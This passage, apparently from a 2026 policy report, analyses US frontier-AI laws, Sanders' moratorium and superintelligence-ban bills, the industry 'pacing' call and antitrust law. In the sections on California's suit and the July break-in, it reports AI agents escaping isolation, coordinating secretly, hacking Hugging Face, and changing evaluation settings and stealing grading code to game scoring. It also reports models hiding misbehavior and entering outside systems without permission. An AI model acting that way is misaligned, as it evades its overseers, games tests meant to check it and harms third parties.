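| Injunction against a model | Yes | Yes | Not provided for | Not provided for | Not provided for |
| Start | Never | Replaced in March 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 |

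All three states now require frontier developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering it.

### Could an official stop a model?

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have let the state stop a frontier model if a judge agreed. The three laws that states adopted give nobody that power. California's Office of Emergency Services can read an alarming report and pass it on, and the attorney general can sue for a fine if a company failed to report, misled the public or broke its own framework.

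From January 2027, the New York and Illinois laws bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licensing requirement, but no official decides whether the models are safe enough. The company has to file the statement, which mostly lists its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and pay its share of the costs. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes for Illinois. Over a year that is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

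These laws can still require a developer to stop training if its own framework says it will do so when a model reaches a certain level of danger. But the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the company can rewrite the framework beforehand, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the framework promises nothing definite, there is little to enforce. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, but does not decide whether a model is safe to release.

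Disclosure may still restrain companies indirectly. Customers, insurers and investors can read the reports, employees can point to the promises, and lawmakers can learn what a stricter law should contain. New York's new AI office can also require more reporting through regulations, without new legislation. Because all of this works slowly, it may not prevent a dangerous release, which can happen in a day.

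### Models that slip under 10^26

All three laws use the same compute threshold, and it is losing its meaning. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. For a capability that once took 10^26 operations:

compute needed after *t* years = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

After one year, it takes about 1.7 × 10^25. After about 15 months, it falls below 10^25, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and after two years it takes about 2.8 × 10^24. The rate is uncertain, but even a threefold gain each year would bring it down to 10^25 in about 25 months.

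This would matter less if the newest models always used enough compute to stay above the threshold while older abilities spread to smaller developers. But Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier, stayed below 10^26. The laws already define training compute broadly, counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

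A model below the 10^26 threshold is not a "frontier model" under these laws, however capable it is. Its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it or cover it in the safety framework. SB 53 "encourages" developers to report critical incidents with such models but does not require it. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer and keeps a few duties that apply to its smaller models. California's whistleblower protections, for instance, extend to warnings about them. A laboratory that reached the frontier of capability without ever crossing the threshold would have no duties under these laws.

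Lawmakers had ways to deal with this but dropped them. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the compute figure every year by regulation, though the agency could not have changed the $100 million condition. That condition might have become the bigger loophole. A run on 30,000 chips for 100 days takes 72 million chip-hours and performs about 10^26 operations on 2023 chips. The bill would have covered this run at $2 per chip-hour, when it would cost $144 million, but not at $1.35, when it would cost $97 million.

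The first version of the RAISE Act also covered models trained on the output of a larger frontier model, a method called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation is one of the easiest ways to get frontier abilities cheaply. The amendment removed the distillation clause as well.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. The first deadline falls 15 months after Newsom signed the law. At the sixfold rate, a model just under the threshold could by then be about as capable as one that would have taken almost 10^27 operations when he signed it.

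The legislature could lower the threshold to 10^25 without much harm to small companies, because the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. But at the same rate, the new threshold would be as outdated in 15 months as the current one is today. A test of capabilities would stay useful longer, but a developer can't run it until there is a model to test. A law could combine the two, using compute to determine who must run tests and the results to determine what happens next. Newsom's 2024 complaint that size is a poor measure of danger therefore still holds, and it also applies to the law he signed.

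### Washington against the states

Congress could override all of these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

In December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists arguments that the order suggests: that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulation or violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

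The first argument is more promising against California's law than against New York's. New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no such limit and may therefore apply outside California, as Morrison Foerster observes. The free speech argument applies to the disclosure duties that remain in these laws, since a company can object that having to publish its views on catastrophic risk forces it to speak. Lawmakers may have made their laws easier to challenge on that ground by replacing a halt with disclosure, although governments routinely require companies to publish warnings and financial reports.

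The three states' laws on frontier models use almost identical definitions, and a company that reports within 72 hours and hires the auditor Illinois requires will have met most of what the other two states require. Another complaint from supporters of a single federal rule, that companies face a patchwork of different laws, is therefore weak for frontier models. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so their rules can work much like national ones.

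The order has not stopped the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. All three states have also prepared for a federal law by agreeing to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting system, though Illinois will do so only if that system also requires outside audits.

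### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, using two older kinds of law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety while developing models that cheat, hide their misbehavior and attack third parties. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

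Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, or a catastrophe happened. A break-in at another company that injures nobody can easily fall outside this definition.

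Bonta also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Eighty violations would come to $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person who received a misleading statement, and a million recipients would bring the total to $5 billion. The court orders could matter more than the money. A judge could, for example, require better isolation and monitoring before OpenAI tests its agents again. For that one company, this would amount to a conditional halt of the kind Newsom vetoed.

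OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is that widespread, it is a reason for a law covering all laboratories, but hardly a defense for any one of them. OpenAI is right that an order against it would not bind its competitors, though they would have good reason to take notice.

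Liability also works slowly. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and METR estimates that models' time horizons double in slightly less time than that. A trial could take years. California's best-known public nuisance case, against makers of lead paint, began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. SB 53 offers no such protection and leaves other legal remedies in place, so a company can publish everything the law requires and still face a suit like Bonta's.

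## Bills in the US Congress to halt data centers and ban superintelligence

The state laws let companies keep building and training as long as they publish their plans and report accidents. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced two bills in Congress that would go further. The March bill would halt the construction of AI data centers, and the September bill would pause the development of frontier models and permanently ban superintelligence. Neither has become law.

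### Which data centers the moratorium covers

Sanders introduced S. 4214 on March 25, with the support of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers a site that passes either of two tests:

- **Use:** the site serves to develop or run AI models "at scale".
- **Equipment:** its peak power exceeds 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

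Neighboring sites under the same control count as one, so a company can't escape by dividing a large data center into small buildings. Racks of ordinary servers often draw less than 10 kilowatts, while a rack of the newest AI chips can draw more than 100. The equipment test therefore picks out likely AI sites without anyone having to find out what runs there, but it also catches some that have nothing to do with AI:

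| Site | Covered? |
|---|---|
| 50 megawatts, built for racks of AI chips but still empty | Yes |
| 30 megawatts, liquid-cooled, simulates car crashes without AI | Yes |
| 30 megawatts, air-cooled, low-power racks, stores photos | No |
| 5 megawatts, runs a chatbot | Only if this is "at scale", which the bill does not define |

A 20-megawatt data center is small for a frontier laboratory. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the site could power about 14,000 chips. At 40% utilization, they would take about seven months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws.

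### What would stop, and for how long

Under the bill, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed", so builders could not start new sites and would have to stop work on half-finished ones. Existing data centers could keep running. The bill does not define "upgrading", which leaves unclear whether owners could replace old chips with newer ones. Newer chips do more work per watt, so replacing them would add computing power without a new building. If replacing chips counts as upgrading, American capacity would stay roughly where it was.

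Sanders chose data centers to slow the advance of AI, according to The Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). The sponsors also wanted time to write strong federal safeguards, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Under a limit on data centers, officials don't have to settle the hardest questions, which are how to define a dangerous model and how to test one. But limiting data centers only loosely limits the danger. A laboratory that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run could make that run several times larger by reassigning chips that serve customers, so the moratorium would affect customers before it affected researchers.

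The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public.
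- New or upgraded data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities affected can approve or reject them.
- They receive no subsidies and create union jobs.

Only the first condition deals directly with dangerous AI. Even if Congress agreed on a strict approval system for frontier models, it would still have to work out how to prevent AI from displacing workers. No country has managed that, so the moratorium, taken literally, is close to a ban.

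The conditions listed in S. 4214 would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The bill would mainly change what happens when Congress does nothing. Today construction continues, but under the bill it would remain halted, and the companies would have to lobby for a new law instead of against one.

### Inspections and export controls

The Department of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine or prison term for building in violation of it. The department would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and finances. The reports would not have to cover the number of chips or the models that developers train on them, so they would help a town worried about its water supply much more than an official looking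 for a dangerous training run.

The bill's opening findings, however, are mostly about AI risk. They quote the 2023 open letter and several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Amodei had said he would favor trying to slow down if other countries did too, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. S. 4214 would halt data center construction in the United States even if other countries did not pause.

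To address foreign competition, the bill would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list above. No country has laws comparable to the whole list, so the controls would at first apply to Britain and Japan as well as China. They would make it harder for other countries to catch up using American hardware, but would not stop China from making its own chips. Chipmakers would also lose most of their buyers at home and abroad, so fewer chips would accumulate than during a pause on training alone.

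### State and local moratoriums

People usually seek local halts for more ordinary reasons. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to halt data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, which would have been the first statewide moratorium. Supporters worried about electricity prices, the grid and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year halt in August 2025 after residents objected to a project near the wells that supply their drinking water.

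A developer can satisfy such a town by supplying its own power and using less water, or it can build in the next county. Neither would reassure someone who fears superintelligence. The two groups can still campaign together, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders and Steve Bannon as allies against data centers. But the alliance may not last if developers build data centers that are quiet and clean and cost their neighbors little.

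### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The second bill limits AI development directly. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and asked them to pause, citing their earlier promises to stop if their systems became too risky, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). On September 3 he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced legislation to force them to pause. They introduced it on September 23.

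The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would also pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, which is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The EU asks companies above it to assess and reduce risks, while the bill would make them stop this work immediately.

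A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would then write the rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This licensing system would replace the pause and would be stricter than anything in California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have let developers assess their own models first.

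The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to ignore a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a model on a company's own servers means deleting the weights and every backup. But a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive, so inspectors could confirm little more than the deletion of the copies they knew about.

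People who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that normally means forced dissolution. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. By contrast, the highest fine in the three state laws is $3 million.

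### How much AI the definition covers

The bill counts a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. The first compares the system with people. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The wording of the first changed between the announcement and the introduction. The summary of September 3, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reports of the introduced bill have "exceeds" or "beats" instead. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already used similar language in a 2025 bill on testing advanced AI, but LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a combination of traits:

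| | Compared with people | How broadly | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Matches or exceeds | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | None |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Exceeds | Most domains or tasks | None |
| Hawley's bill | Matches or exceeds | Most domains | Long periods of autonomy and potential self-modification |

Suppose officials test a model on 100 mental tasks, and it does better than an ordinary adult on 80 and better than a leading specialist on 30. Under the September 3 wording, it probably counts as superintelligence by either comparison, since 30 tasks can be a broad range. Under the wording as introduced, it counts only when compared with the ordinary adult.

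Today's frontier models write software, prove theorems, translate, and summarize legal documents. Compared with an ordinary adult, they probably meet the first wording already and may well meet the second. The sponsors clearly mean something stronger, because they would hardly need a temporary pause for systems they had just banned permanently. But a court would have to apply the wording as written. The law could specify which people the systems are to be compared with and let the department publish the tasks.

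The second definition avoids the comparison but is harder to test. Nobody can safely let a model try to overthrow humanity, so officials would have to infer the ability from smaller experiments. The summary also mentions "undermining the U.S. government", which an effective propaganda tool might do.

The widest provision may be the one on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these traits, which it lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. If Roll Call is right, the ban on deception alone could cover most frontier models on sale, because almost any good chatbot can deceive someone, for example by playing a character convincingly.

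### What ends the pause

The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, which could take months or years. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it took over existing agencies and their staff. The EU took two years after its AI Act entered into force to begin enforcing the rules for models. Federal departments nearly always have vacancies, so the pause could last indefinitely if "fully staffed" is read literally.

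The president could shorten the pause by filling the department's posts quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty. A fixed minimum and maximum length would reduce this power, as would a list of the rules the department had to finish before the pause could end.

### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors' best evidence comes from incidents inside the laboratories that summer. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that over 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and were coordinating in secret. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late, but the bill covers development, so it would apply to models in testing, where the EU's powers are disputed.

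The office also quotes promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could not make their systems safe enough. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar contend that none of the three companies took meaningful steps to keep its promise. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in early August, though this did not amount to halting development.

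Some of the companies' own employees support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go very well or very badly and that nobody should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

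Progressives want both Congress and Democratic presidential candidates to make the ban a priority, according to Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. In July, Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed an AI agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. By September he thought this did not go far enough and backed a pause, Common Dreams reports.

Other people who worry about AI would not go as far. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He wants an enforceable agreement between the United States and China. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had called the idea of a moratorium "idiocy" in March, arguing that China would move faster.

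Casar acknowledged that some in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the American pause would start first. The United States leads China by about seven months and could lose that lead before negotiators agreed on an agenda. A short pause could still help the talks by showing that Washington was serious. British lawmakers also have a bill to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), but it would not slow any Chinese laboratory.

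### President Trump's opposition

On September 22, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He described AI as a race that the United States was leading "by a lot" and would keep leading. He also said he would call all AI "superintelligence", the term for what the bill would ban, because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

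Sanders wants China to limit AI as well. In May, before talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, he urged them to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. In September he again asked Trump to work with Xi on limits.

The administration used export-control law to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks in June, so it does not object to every halt. Trump rejects a general limit, which would also apply to companies whose models officials had no particular complaint about.

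### Courts and Congress

If either bill passed, companies would probably challenge it in court. Owners of half-built data centers could invoke the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled in *Tahoe-Sierra* that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as taking the land. S. 4214 has no end date, which would give data center owners a better case than the Tahoe landowners had.

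The superintelligence ban is easier to challenge in court because it carries prison terms. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and an engineer who starts a training run can't be sure whether the resulting system will outperform people in most domains. The requirement to submit a plan first would help, because the department could warn a company before anyone committed a crime, but only once the department existed.

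Neither challenge is likely soon. The superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, they would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

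## The 2026 call by AI companies to slow down, and antitrust law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each promised to stop if a model became too dangerous, long before Sanders and Casar proposed to make AI companies do so. In September 2026 the heads of several companies went further and called for the industry to slow down together, and four consumers sued over that call within a week.

### Promises to stop

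Anthropic made the first promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set safeguards for each level of danger a model might reach, and committed the company to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. It promised not to release a model that still posed a "high" risk after all precautions, and to stop developing one whose risk remained "critical".

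Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing models with critical risk. Under its definition, a model posed critical risk only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could continue developing its own.

The other two companies later loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its original promise in February 2026. According to TIME, the new version committed the company to delay development only if its leaders thought it was both ahead of its competitors and facing a significant risk of catastrophe.

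All three promises therefore came to depend on what competitors did, which makes them weakest in a close race, when they would matter most.

### Faster progress and the July break-in

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, and that transparency laws and export controls were not enough. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and advance beyond anyone's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not yet call for a slowdown. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

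That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents built on the others' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

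Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but other companies had similar, less severe incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

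### Amodei's plan for pacing

Days later, on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

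That forecast is Amodei's own judgment. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons would grow three- to tenfold over the same period. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to seize the internet. But OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July group, so a company could easily discover a more capable one too late.

By "pacing", Amodei means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue. He proposed three steps:

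1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organization such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines the training process as well as finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
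3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and can presumably ask them to leave. Access also helps the public only if the evaluators may publish what they find, and Anthropic had the right to redact METR's October assessment.

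Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause came too early, and compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that now that there are better models to study, an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

### How much delay the lead over China allows

Amodei also wants to keep the American lead over China, and this limits the delay that his second step can achieve. Suppose American companies slow to half speed while Chinese ones continue as before. After 14 months the Americans have made seven months of normal progress, and a seven-month lead, Epoch AI's estimate, has disappeared. A milder slowdown would use up the lead more gradually, but the rule is the same:

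delay gained by slowing alone = lead lost

Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Using all of it to slow down would therefore gain at most a year, the low end of what he wants. To gain two years, the United States would need China to slow down as well, or would have to slow China by restricting its supply of chips. Amodei wants both safety talks with China and tighter export controls, although the controls could make the talks harder.

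Commentators disagree about how much of the American lead over China is worth keeping. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model does not guarantee military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and logistics. If Bauschard is right, American companies could safely give up more of their lead than Amodei allows.

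### Who agreed, and who suspected a trick

Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees the company was considering a slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter article on Amodei's proposals. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, as did Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

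The heads of the leading labs had refused to sign the open letter in 2023, so their agreement in 2026 was a big change. But it required little of them, because nobody had committed to a speed, a date or a penalty.

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, made an objection related to David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, though he started from very different views. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation, but does not trust the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row, was preparing to sell shares to the public and put its potential market at $30 trillion.

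A company in first place has something to gain if everyone slows down at once, because its competitors then need longer to catch up. Antitrust law rests on this suspicion. The leader's potential gain is a reason to have someone else set and check the limit, but it hardly shows that a limit is unnecessary.

### Why competitors may not agree to hold back

If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes scarce and both can charge more. Neither could raise prices alone, because customers would go to the other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, therefore forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". An agreement to improve products more slowly is suspect for the same reason, since customers get less for their money and no competitor offers anything better.

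Taken literally, the law would ban almost every contract, so courts apply it in two ways:

- **Per se illegality.** Some agreements among competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, nearly always harm customers. A court condemns them without asking whether the companies had a good reason. The Justice Department can also prosecute them as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.
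- **The rule of reason.** For other agreements, the plaintiff first has to show real harm to competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them.

A bare agreement to cap what models can do looks a lot like a limit on output. The companies would probably argue that judges should not condemn such an unfamiliar arrangement without examining it, and the Supreme Court has been cautious about expanding the category of agreements that are illegal per se. But even if a court accepted that argument, the companies might still lose once it examined the agreement.

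The obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that a defendant can't argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is unreasonable, and that only Congress can decide that an industry is safer with less competition.

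Amodei's argument for joint limits is very close to the engineers'. He writes that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" makes AI's risks more acute. That may be true, and a good reason for Congress to act, but in court it is close to the one defense that the engineers' case rules out.

Companies have faced antitrust action before over agreements to slow a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those cases concerned technology that protected people, whereas the AI companies say they would slow a dangerous one. A judge might well give weight to that difference, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected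 the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

The 1978 ruling leaves room for cooperation that does not suppress competition. Companies can share warnings about a security flaw or develop a common test for dangerous abilities while each still decides for itself how quickly to build its next model. The legal risk rises sharply once they agree on how to act on the test results.

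### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action in federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to Musk's xAI. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

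The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer. In it, he wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to the complaint, asking for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and going ahead without one shows intent.

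The alleged harm is that subscriptions are worth less because the underlying models improve more slowly, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month and the slowdown makes each subscription worth 5% less. Subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and triple damages would be $360 million. The companies could afford that, but an injunction might forbid them to coordinate at all.

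The plaintiffs would need to show what the companies agreed to, and this is the weakest part of their case. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion and commits SpaceXAI to nothing. A company may also legally follow a competitor's example if it decides to do so independently. Lehane's statement is better evidence because it describes cooperation, but weeks of talks about safety are not yet an agreement to slow down.

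The harm is just as hard to prove. The plaintiffs would have to show which models they would otherwise have received, and when. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, which makes this even harder.

If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, however, the engineers' case helps them a great deal. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears are fake, and under that precedent they don't have to. The lawsuit is at an early stage. The companies can first try to end it by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint, before either side has to hand over internal documents. If the judge refuses, the plaintiffs could obtain the records of those weeks of talks.

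### Legal ways to coordinate

People who otherwise agree on little opposed Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks that needs no waiver.

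Companies have several other routes:

| Route | Protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue | Consumers and states can still sue |
| Standards body | Judges normally apply the rule of reason | A standard that limits competition can still be illegal |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defense against antitrust suits | The government has to sponsor and supervise it |
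| A law that sets the limit | Companies no longer need an agreement with each other | Congress has to pass it |

A business review letter would be the quickest option, but it would not have prevented consumers from bringing *Buist*. A standards body offers more protection for technical work such as test methods, but not for companies that misuse the standards process. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that they had no immunity from an antitrust suit.

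The Defense Production Act is the existing law that comes closest to allowing what Amodei asked for. During the covid pandemic, federal officials used it to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It would work for AI only if the administration wanted a slowdown, and Trump has rejected one.

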